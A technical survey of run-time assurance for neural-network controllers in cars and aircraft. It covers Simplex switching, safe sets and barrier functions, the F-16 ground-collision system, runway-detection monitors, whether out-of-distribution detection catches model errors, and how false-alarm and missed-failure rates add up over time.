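The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may contain a neural network, normally runs the machine. A much simpler safety controller, which engineers have verified in advance, serves as a backup, and a decision module chooses which controller's commands reach the motors and brakes. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the older design.

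The decision module has to act while recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the controller can keep the system within those rules. A car two feet from a wall and driving toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no controller can prevent the crash.

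Suppose a car drives at $v = 20$ m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take $t = 0.5$ seconds to respond and then slow the car by $a = 6$ m/s². If the safety controller brakes as hard as it can, the switch must come at a distance of at least

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 \text{ m}.$$

At 10 m/s, 13.3 metres is enough. A rule with one fixed distance would act too late on a fast road or too early in town, so the safe set has to be defined by both distance and speed.

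The 43-metre figure also depends on the car holding its speed until the brakes respond. The network may be accelerating the car at 3 m/s² when the switch happens. If that acceleration continues during the delay, the car covers 10.4 metres, reaches 21.5 m/s and needs another 38.5 metres to stop, or 49 metres in total. If the decision module checks only every 0.1 seconds, the car can get closer and speed up between checks, which adds about 3 metres. A common way to set this margin, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the safe set according to how fast the state can change and the length of a time step. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes another rule, which is to predict what would happen if the advanced controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller then took over.

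Both rules need an accurate model of the car. If a wet road halves the car's maximum deceleration to 3 m/s², the stopping distance rises from the original 43 metres to 77. A proof that assumed dry asphalt no longer applies.

The decision module also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If the car stopped braking as soon as it was back in the safe set, the network might accelerate again, and the car would lurch as control switched back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues call a design "latched" if the backup stays in control until a stated release condition is met, such as a complete stop.

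### Computing the safe set

A short formula describes the safe set for a car and a wall. Most machines have no such formula, so engineers compute the set in other ways.

Reachability analysis starts with the collision states and adds every state from which even the best available control would end in a collision. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set. The usual numerical method solves the Hamilton–Jacobi equation on a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, a grid over distance and speed has 10,000 points, and a grid over six variables has a trillion.

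A barrier function avoids the grid. Engineers look for a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and prove that some available command always keeps it from falling below zero. For the car, ignoring the brake delay, $h = d - v^2/12$ works, because it is the distance left over after full braking. A safety filter then accepts only commands for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h.$$

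This lets the margin $h$ shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets. With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the car's acceleration may be at most $6h/v - 6$. At 20 m/s, the filter and a simple switch compare as follows:

| Distance to obstacle | Simplex switch | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | any command | accelerate by at most 2 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | any command | do not accelerate |
| 45 m | any command | brake by at least 2.5 m/s² |
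| 33.3 m | brake by 6 m/s² | brake by 6 m/s² |

The filter brakes earlier and more gently, but it needs a suitable $h$, which is hard to find for a complicated machine. Sets that engineers compute in advance are also often much smaller than the largest possible one, which rules out safe manoeuvres. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adds that safety filters can chatter, or switch rapidly between commands. It describes Simplex as well suited to real-time systems with little computing power.

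A machine can also test each state during operation by simulating its backup manoeuvre. Let $\varphi(\theta, x)$ be the state it would reach $\theta$ seconds after starting the manoeuvre from $x$. The function $h$ is now positive as long as the machine obeys its limits, and $h_b$ is positive inside a small backup set in which it can stay indefinitely, such as standing still. The state $x$ is safe if

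$$h_I(x) = \min\Bigl\{\min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h(\varphi(\theta, x)),\; h_b(\varphi(T, x))\Bigr\} \ge 0.$$

This method simulates the manoeuvre to check that the machine would obey its limits throughout and end in the backup set. An aircraft can't stand still in the air, but it can end the manoeuvre by circling. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this method copes better with changing surroundings because only the simulation needs updating. Its predictions get less accurate the longer the manoeuvre lasts.

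Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the safety controller. In one of their case studies, neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands still kept groups of F-16s from colliding.

### Two systems on the F-16

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on its F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in the role of the advanced controller. Pilots can pass out in a tight turn or lose track of which way is up. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, counts 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which an F-16 flew into the ground while under control, causing 24 deaths.

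The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the predicted path meets the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G, according to the Air Force Reserve Command. The height the aircraft needs for this depends on its speed, as the car's braking distance does. Gravity cancels roughly one of the five G, so a jet diving at 45° and 200 m/s pulls out along a circle with a radius of about 1 kilometre. It loses about 300 metres during the pull-out, plus 140 metres for each second it spends rolling upright.

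Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the designers' requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them up would interfere with their work, so Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to act.

Shapiro reports that Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 development test flights without a failure. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 G, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, most recently in July 2020 (*Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*). The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that in two such incidents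 the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped, but would have been too late on their own.

Auto GCAS takes over completely, which is acceptable for an emergency that few pilots ever experience. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler system for aircraft that fly close to their limits all the time. It computes $h_I$ by simulating a backup manoeuvre, then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

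$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\, u_{\text{backup}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0 far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set. When $\lambda$ is 0.4, the aircraft pulls 4 G if the pilot commands 6 G and the backup commands 1 G.

Singletary and colleagues tested the system on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on G-force, altitude and position. The aircraft stayed within all the limits, even when the pilot tried to break them. The researchers believe this was the first use of barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Fourteen successes are too few to establish a low failure rate, because a system that failed one time in five would still succeed in all 14 scenarios about 4% of the time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* also describes blended controllers as difficult to certify formally.

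### From collision avoidance to learned taxiing

Ground-collision avoidance also led to an industry standard. NASA extended the work to small drones between 2015 and 2017, and the standards body ASTM International then set up a working group that published practice F3269 in October 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

F3269 applies to aircraft with a "complex function", such as a neural network, that engineers cannot practically verify by the usual methods. It calls for a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions and an input manager that supplies the data. When the monitor finds that the complex function is working incorrectly or driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, it disconnects the function and starts a recovery. Designers have to determine the safe boundaries and show which hazards the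 system covers. A safety assessment determines how rigorously they must develop each part. The practice allows run-time assurance to replace or supplement assurance at design time, but it does not determine whether a regulator will give credit for it.

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) presents a demonstration based on the 2017 edition. A network estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and the steering follows that estimate. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains how three conventional monitors estimate the same distance without the network:

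| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | adds up measured velocity | normally |
| Conventional image processing | finds the painted line by its edges | if satellite navigation is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial sensors | add up measured acceleration | if both of the others are missing |

The inertial monitor comes last because its errors grow quickly. An acceleration error of only 0.01 m/s² shifts the estimated position by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 4.5 metres after 30.

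The system uses the best available estimate to predict where the aircraft would come to rest, then orders it to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, but the system uses it only to decide when the aircraft may resume after slowing or stopping. Software tools generated the selection and command logic from formal specifications, along with a proof that the logic is correct.

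Cofer's team tested the design with networks they had trained badly on purpose. One was trained only on morning images and tested by taxiing at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested by taxiing at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These tests show that the architecture can limit the effects of a badly trained network, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for defects that nobody thought to build in. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. On a taxiway they can, because satellite navigation and a painted line provide the same information as the network. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) applies the idea to collision avoidance, with a backup planner that can replace the network's plan.

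A machine that stays within its safety limits can still fail its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) fed a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as which lane and speed to aim for. Run-time checks on the car's immediate safety were not enough to keep it on its mission, so the framework also checks whether each command fits the mission. The result was the same when a trained network issued the commands.

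### When the estimate comes from the network in doubt

The 43-metre rule works only if the car's estimate of the distance to the obstacle is accurate. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* states that a Simplex system is safe only if the safety controller and the decision module both work correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If the network overestimates the distance by 10 metres, the decision module switches to the safety controller at 33 metres instead of 43, and the car hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s (39 km/h). If the network misses the obstacle altogether, the decision module does not switch to the safety controller at all.

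Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, make this objection to safety filters in general. The filters assume that the machine knows its state perfectly, or at least within known bounds. If the distance could be wrong by up to 5 metres, the filter can allow for that by switching at 48 metres. But a camera network's error may have no useful bound in conditions unlike its training data, which is when the car most needs protection.

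One solution is to give the decision module its own sensors. The taxiing system did this, although fog or a dirty lens would presumably affect its image-processing monitor as well as the network. Auto GCAS doesn't need a camera because terrain is fixed and can be stored in a map, but a stored map can't show where other aircraft are. In 2017 the Air Force Research Laboratory flight-tested a version that also prevents mid-air collisions, although the fighters lacked a suitable data link to share their positions.

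Separate sensors can also fail together. On 6 May 2023, an F-16 in South Korea had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off. In less than 30 seconds it lost its inertial navigation, its main horizon display and Auto GCAS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024). The pilot became disoriented in cloud, one of the situations Auto GCAS is designed for, and ejected at 710 feet.

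Even when they work, independent sensors mainly help with geometric limits, such as a distance or the edge of a runway, and help much less when safety depends on what an object is.

### Planning a manoeuvre that works without the camera

Sinha and colleagues accept that some tasks need the network. Their design, fallback-safe control, uses the network while it seems reliable but always keeps a fallback that doesn't depend on it. They look for a recovery set, a set of states where the machine can stay safe using only simple measurements such as speed. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a set because it no longer needs to see obstacles.

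At every time step, the controller computes two plans. The normal plan uses the network's position estimate and pursues the task. The fallback plan brings the machine to the recovery set within a fixed number of steps and, after the first step, uses only the simple measurements. It must work for every position error within a chosen bound and for every expected gust of wind. Both plans must begin with the same action, so if a monitor raises an alarm one step later, the machine has already taken the first step of the fallback plan and can carry out the rest.

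In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road on which it must not land. The controller kept a landing site on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. Another controller looked for a landing site only after its vision had failed, and the drone came down on the road. In a second simulation, the drone was already landing and the fallback was to fly up and away. Both simulations assumed a perfect monitor.

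A real monitor may miss the moment when the network's error exceeds the bound. Sinha and colleagues therefore set the alarm threshold with a form of conformal prediction. They record complete runs and keep only the monitor's score at the first excessive error in each. If $N$ recorded runs contain such an error, then

$$P(\text{missed failure}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{N+1} + D,$$

where $\delta$ is a risk level that the designer chooses and $D$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the failures in operation differ from the recorded ones. With 49 recorded failures and no such difference, the bound is $\delta$ plus 2%. If the new failures are entirely different, $D$ can reach 1 and the bound promises nothing.

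Sinha and colleagues tested the complete design on taxiing in a flight simulator. The network had learned from 40,000 images of clear mornings, then had to work at other times of day, in rain and in snow. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. They set the threshold with 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. The rate of missed failures stayed below the bound at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even with a bound of 5%. With a bound of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have left the runway, so fewer than a fifth of the stops were unnecessary.

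This answers the objection for machines that have a suitable recovery set. The aircraft in the simulator could always brake, because its speed sensor kept working and nothing else was on the runway. During a landing, the aircraft could break off the approach and climb away using its inertial and air-data sensors, provided the climb path is clear of terrain and other traffic. But a car in the middle lane of a motorway can brake without a camera and still not be safe, because it would be stationary in fast traffic, and it can't reach the hard shoulder without seeing what is beside it.

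## Do unfamiliar inputs and model errors coincide?

A fallback is useful only if a monitor triggers it at the right time, and engineers disagree about what the trigger should be. Supporters of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection argue that a network usually does well on inputs like its training data and worse on others, so an unfamiliar input is a reasonable sign that the network may be wrong. Critics reply that unfamiliarity and error are different properties, so a monitor built to detect one may detect the other poorly.

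### A perfect detector of unfamiliar images

Guérin and colleagues regard OOD detection as a stand-in for the real task of finding the model's errors. To test how well it serves this purpose, they simulated a detector that perfectly separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This was easy because they had assembled the test sets and knew where every image came from.

The familiar images came from three standard collections of small pictures, two of animals and objects and one of house numbers. Guérin and colleagues paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets. Three sets had new classes, three had brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three had adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to make a network fail. Using two network designs with each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

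Even when the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the scenarios. It missed a larger share with altered images and attacks. Its alarms about new classes were always justified, because the network could not classify those images correctly, but many of its alarms about altered images were false.

In a test with 10,000 original photographs and 10,000 strongly brightened copies, the network would make 630 errors on the originals, at 93.7% accuracy, and 4,480 on the copies, at 55.2%. A perfect OOD detector would reject all the copies and none of the originals. It would catch 88% of the errors, and 45% of the images it rejected would have been misclassified. If only one image in a hundred were brightened, the same detector would catch 7% of the errors, because nearly all of them would occur on ordinary photographs.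 A test set with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images therefore makes an OOD detector look much more useful than it would be in a machine that rarely encounters unfamiliar inputs.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that OOD tests did not reliably show which ones detect errors best. Box abstraction, for example, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images.

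Whether a monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs or errors also affects how engineers should build it. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. An OOD detector should treat those images as familiar, but engineers should not train an error detector to accept similar inputs. Leaving misclassified images out of the data used to build a box-abstraction monitor raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose monitor thresholds, also defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong answers, whether or not the input is familiar.

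### Why common detectors miss unfamiliar images

Guérin and colleagues assumed a perfect OOD detector for the sake of argument. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the most common detectors cannot come close to one, because they use the features or class scores of a network that learned only to separate known classes. Learning to tell cats from dogs does not require a network to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane. If an aeroplane shares the features that the network uses to tell cats from dogs, the network may classify it as a cat with high confidence.

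Li and colleagues trained a network to classify images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it images of dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost completely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of images in 1,000 classes, and trained a simple classifier on their features to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The classifier could not fully separate the two groups, even though it was trained on examples of the unfamiliar images, which a real monitor would not have in advance. Li and colleagues treat its errors as a limit for every feature-based detector, although a more flexible classifier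 might do somewhat better.

Even when the features contain the necessary information, a detector needs a way to pick out the relevant ones. Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the most informative directions in feature space, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on other sets.

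Softmax confidence and similar scores do not separate uncertainty about which class an image belongs to from uncertainty about whether it belongs to any known class. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so confidence in any one label is low even though the images are familiar. Conversely, ImageNet networks often gave high confidence to pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes. A softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images.

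These two mistakes are not equally serious for safety monitoring. An alarm about a familiar photograph with several objects counts as a false alarm in an OOD test, but the network may well have chosen the wrong label, in which case the alarm is useful. A confident answer about a striped texture is a missed failure in both an OOD test and a test of error detection, because the texture is unfamiliar and every class the network could choose is wrong.

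### Larger models, ensembles and outlier training

Larger models trained on more varied data are better at rejecting unfamiliar images, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. At the same 95% setting, the smallest ImageNet network accepted 83% of a difficult set of unfamiliar images, while the largest model, trained on internet-scale data, accepted 56%. Even so, a monitor that accepts more than half of these images is a weak safeguard.

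Li and colleagues consider ensembles and Bayesian methods trained on unlimited familiar data. There would be almost no uncertainty about the network's parameters, so the members of an ensemble would agree even on unfamiliar images, and disagreement could no longer be used to detect them. Real networks never reach this limit, but in a test with three classes and a Bayesian version of a network's last layer, detection of unfamiliar images got worse as the amount of training data increased.

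Outlier exposure trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images. In a test on small photographs of animals and vehicles, it improved the detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. It also reduced the network's accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. Using it to make a runway detector more cautious could therefore make the detector less accurate in fog.

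Adding an "anything else" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Density models have a problem that goes beyond their preference for smooth images. Li and colleagues show it with a single number $x$. Familiar values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar values follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A density model with the correct mean of 0 flags values that are far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.85. A model with an absurd mean of −100 simply flags larger values. Its AUROC is higher:

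$$P(x_{\text{unfamiliar}} > x_{\text{familiar}}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.92,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The worse description of the familiar data makes the better detector because the best test compares two densities, $p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})$ and $p(x \mid \text{familiar})$, and the training data provide information about only one of them.

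### What familiar data alone can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study this gap in general in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call detection learnable for a family of situations if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error in each one. They prove that no algorithm can do this for the family of all situations, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. For instance, a pale strip at dusk might be a runway like those in the training images or a road unlike any of them. The best decision depends on how often such roads occur, which the training images don't show.

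Detection of unfamiliar inputs can remain unlearnable even when they never overlap with familiar ones, if the detector can draw only boundaries of limited complexity. It is learnable in some narrower cases, including images that clearly differ from the training data in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the results to AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, so choosing a better threshold alone would not remove the difficulty.

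Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They let the necessary number of training examples vary between situations, instead of requiring one number that is enough for all. Detection is then learnable whenever unfamiliar inputs stay at least a known distance $\tau$ from familiar ones. Their algorithm accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region.

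If ten features each range from 0 to 1, all combinations are familiar and $\tau$ is 0.1, covering the region takes at least $5^{10}$ examples, or almost 10 million. Real images probably occupy a much smaller region, but nobody can specify a safe $\tau$ for everything that a camera might see. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that non-overlap is not enough, even under their weaker requirement, without a minimum distance or some other restriction. They suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. An engineer would still have to show that the data from a particular road or airfield has those properties.

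### The case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs anyway

Supporters of OOD detection reasonably reply that every input from a new class leads to a wrong answer. They also point out that the critics' strongest examples of harmless unfamiliar inputs are altered images of known things, such as a runway in light fog.

Supporters of out-of-distribution (OOD) monitoring can defend an alarm as a precaution even when the network is right, because a correct answer on one foggy image does not make up for the lack of tests in fog. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that an OOD monitor will reject images the network handles well, but they consider a high rejection rate acceptable for conditions that are rare in practice.

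A monitor that examines only the image, such as a check on brightness or edges, also has the advantage of being unaffected by what happens inside the network. Noise that distorts the network's features may also mislead a monitor that uses those features. Li and colleagues' criticism of classifier features and class scores does not apply to a check on brightness or edges.

Among the critics, Guérin and colleagues still recommend including unfamiliar inputs when testing how well a monitor detects errors, and note that studies of error detection rarely do so. Valentin and colleagues use a criterion between the two positions, which is whether task-relevant features are present inside the network. A monitor using it would discard an estimate made without those features, even if the image looked ordinary and the network was confident.

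### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues compared the approaches on their runway detector, a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used network that finds objects in a single pass. They trained it for 20 rounds, validated it on 1,458 images of five other runways, and tested it on the 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways.

A predicted box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two boxes covered together. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it. The 70% threshold is strict for object detection but not necessarily for navigation, because a box 64 pixels wide could be 11 pixels too far to one side and still count as correct.

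The monitors worked in series:

- The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the approach cone.
- The OOD monitor checked the four simple image properties, such as brightness and entropy.
- The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor applied box abstraction to the network's features for each runway box it had drawn.

Without a monitor, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are shares of all 2,212 images, and the last column is calculated from them.

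| Monitors | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Alarms justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors nearly halved the share of wrong answers that got through, from 20.2% to 10.5%. But they also rejected images that the detector had got right, which made up 31.1% of all images. The detector was wrong on only about 215 of the roughly 900 rejected images, or about one in four.

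The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images, so about 20% of random alarms would have been justified, almost the same as for the ODD and OOD monitors. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images and reduced accepted errors to 10.5% of all images. Rejecting as many images at random would have reduced them to 12.0%, which is not much worse. Among the images that all three monitors accepted, the detector was still wrong 17.7% of the time. The OMS monitor alone rejected only 11% of the images, and the detector was wrong on 18.1% of those it accepted.

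Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement one another because their combined safety gain comes close to the sum of their separate gains. The monitors caught largely different errors, but so would three monitors that rejected images at random. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the ODD and OOD monitors recognize different kinds of error.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images for a safety-critical system, although the scoring could be disputed. The test set included images from outside the approach cone, where the system was never meant to operate and where the ODD monitor is meant to reject even correct answers. The OOD monitor was also deliberately simple.

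### The same monitors on corrupted images

On the ordinary test images, the results favour the critics of OOD detection. Dario and colleagues then applied five kinds of corruption to every image at three levels, leaving the recorded position and attitude unchanged. The ODD monitor could not detect these changes, so they tested only the other two. Four of the 15 results show how much the comparison depends on the corruption:

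| Corruption | Wrong without a monitor | OOD: wrong, accepted | OOD: right, rejected | OMS: wrong, accepted | OMS: right, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |
| Strong brightening | 60.5% | 0% | 39.5% | 40.1% | 9.8% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

Under strong noise, the OOD monitor caught every error by rejecting every image, which is sensible when four in five answers are wrong. The OMS monitor, which is meant to detect errors, rejected only 6% of the wrong answers but 46% of the right ones. This is probably because the detector often drew no box in the noise, which left the monitor with no features to check.

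OOD detection is harder to defend in strong fog. The OOD monitor rejected 95% of the foggy images, but the detector was right on 71% of them. About 30% of the alarms were justified, the same as for random rejection. The monitor identified foggy images but not which of them the detector would get wrong.

The OOD monitor did not react to medium frosted-glass blur. With this blur, each monitor missed about 85% of the detector's errors, and the two together still missed 71%. Most of the errors produced features inside the OMS monitor's boxes.

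Dario and colleagues conclude that an OOD monitor should first remove clearly abnormal images and leave the finer decisions to an OMS monitor. The results for noise and brightening support that order. The argument that abnormal conditions are rare is a less convincing defence of this OOD monitor, because most of its needless rejections would occur in normal conditions. It rejected 15% of the uncorrupted images even though the detector was right on them, and an aircraft would lose correct detections this way on every clear day.

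### A test that would settle the matter

Software generated all of these corruptions, and the test images were synthetic. The runway dataset also contains real landing footage, but Dario and colleagues left it out because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images and would have had to adapt it to real ones first. The drone flights over mannequins come closer to a real test, since they recorded what the network detected both inside and outside its operating limits, but there were only twelve flights, all over one airfield.

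A decisive test would use recordings of ordinary flights and of real changes such as fog, snow, a dirty lens and unfamiliar airports. Engineers would run the exact network the aircraft will carry and label each answer right or wrong, counting missed runways as errors. They would then set the OOD and OMS monitors to reject the same share of images and count the errors each one caught. The recordings would have to match the mix of conditions expected in service, since an even split between clear and foggy flights would favour the OOD monitor.

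OOD detection would be worthwhile for that aircraft if most errors occurred in a few unfamiliar conditions, even if the monitor could not pick out individual errors within those conditions. If most errors occurred on ordinary clear approaches, even a perfect OOD detector would miss them, and the effort would be better spent on predicting the network's errors or improving the network.

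## How many false alarms and missed failures can be promised

An engineer who has chosen what to monitor still has to tell an airline how often the alarm will sound for no reason and how often it will miss a network error. Statisticians can bound both rates without knowing how the network works. But their proofs assume that the data seen in operation resemble the data used to set the alarm threshold. Safety engineers therefore doubt that the bounds hold when the data differ, which is when a monitor is needed most.

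### From rates per image to alarms per hour

A camera that takes ten images per second takes 36,000 an hour, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise 360 false alarms an hour. One false alarm in ten hours would require a rate of one in 360,000 images. Benchmark false-alarm rates are much higher. The best OOD detector trained without unfamiliar examples had a rate of about 45% when set to detect 95% of the difficult images, which would mean about 16,200 false alarms an hour.

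Missed failures add up too. Suppose the network is wrong on one image in 1,000, and the monitor catches 95% of these errors with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In an hour, it catches 34 errors and misses two, and only about 9% of its alarms point to actual errors.

Designers often reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row before acting, but the figure of one run of three false alarms every 28 hours assumes that errors are independent from image to image. If each false alarm instead has an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next image, the same 1% rate produces about 72 runs of false alarms an hour, and 46 of them last for at least three images. Waiting for three in a row then still gives a false alarm every 78 seconds on average. Dependence this strong is realistic, since a low sun that dazzles the camera for a minute affects 600 consecutive images.

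Waiting for three detections in a row also delays justified alarms. If the monitor detects each wrong image with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the alarm takes 3.7 images on average. At 50%, it takes 14 images, or 1.4 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers almost 100 metres. A failure that lasts only two images never triggers an alarm.

### Adding up weak evidence

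A filter that counts alarms ignores how high each score was. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, uses this information. If $f$ is the distribution of the score $s_t$ in normal operation and $g$ its distribution after a change, the method computes

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(s_t)}{f(s_t)}\right)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. The logarithm is negative on average before the change and positive after it. Resetting negative sums to zero prevents a long normal period from delaying the alarm.

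Suppose the score averages 0 in normal operation and 1 after the change, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The logarithm is then $s_t - 0.5$. A standard approximation for independent scores gives these figures at ten images per second:

| Average time between false alarms | Threshold | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8.6 | 1.8 s |
| 100 hours | 13.2 | 2.7 s |
| 10,000 hours | 17.8 | 3.6 s |

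Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only 0.9 seconds to the detection delay, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows in proportion to it. But even with an average of 100 hours between false alarms, the chance of one on a ten-hour flight is roughly 10%. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that some methods limit the probability of a false alarm instead of the average time between them, which often makes the delay longer.

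Results on driving data are less impressive than those in the table. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, monitored software that predicts the paths of nearby vehicles. The software's errors switch between a low and a high level as traffic changes, even when nothing unfamiliar has happened, so Guo and Su keep a separate sum and threshold for each level. In simulations where each level tended to persist, this cut the detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps, but a false alarm still occurred about every 2,200 steps, or about every four minutes at ten steps per second. The simulated runs lasted only 3,000 steps, so they could not measure intervals of several hours.

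CUSUM also requires some idea of what the errors will look like after the change. When Guo and Su replaced the true distribution $g$ with a rough guess, the delay rose from 8.2 to 12.4 steps, while the false-alarm rate hardly changed. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) avoids the guess by comparing pairs of consecutive errors with pairs from the training data. It reports delays 15% to 35% shorter than the best comparable method's.

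They also show that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, even when successive errors are dependent. But the rate of growth depends on the data, so engineers still have to measure how often false alarms occur. Both studies tested detection on small artificial alterations to recorded paths. Both monitors need the true error soon after each prediction. A car can observe where other vehicles went, but a landing aircraft has no labelled image to compare with the network's runway box.

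### What the conformal guarantee covers

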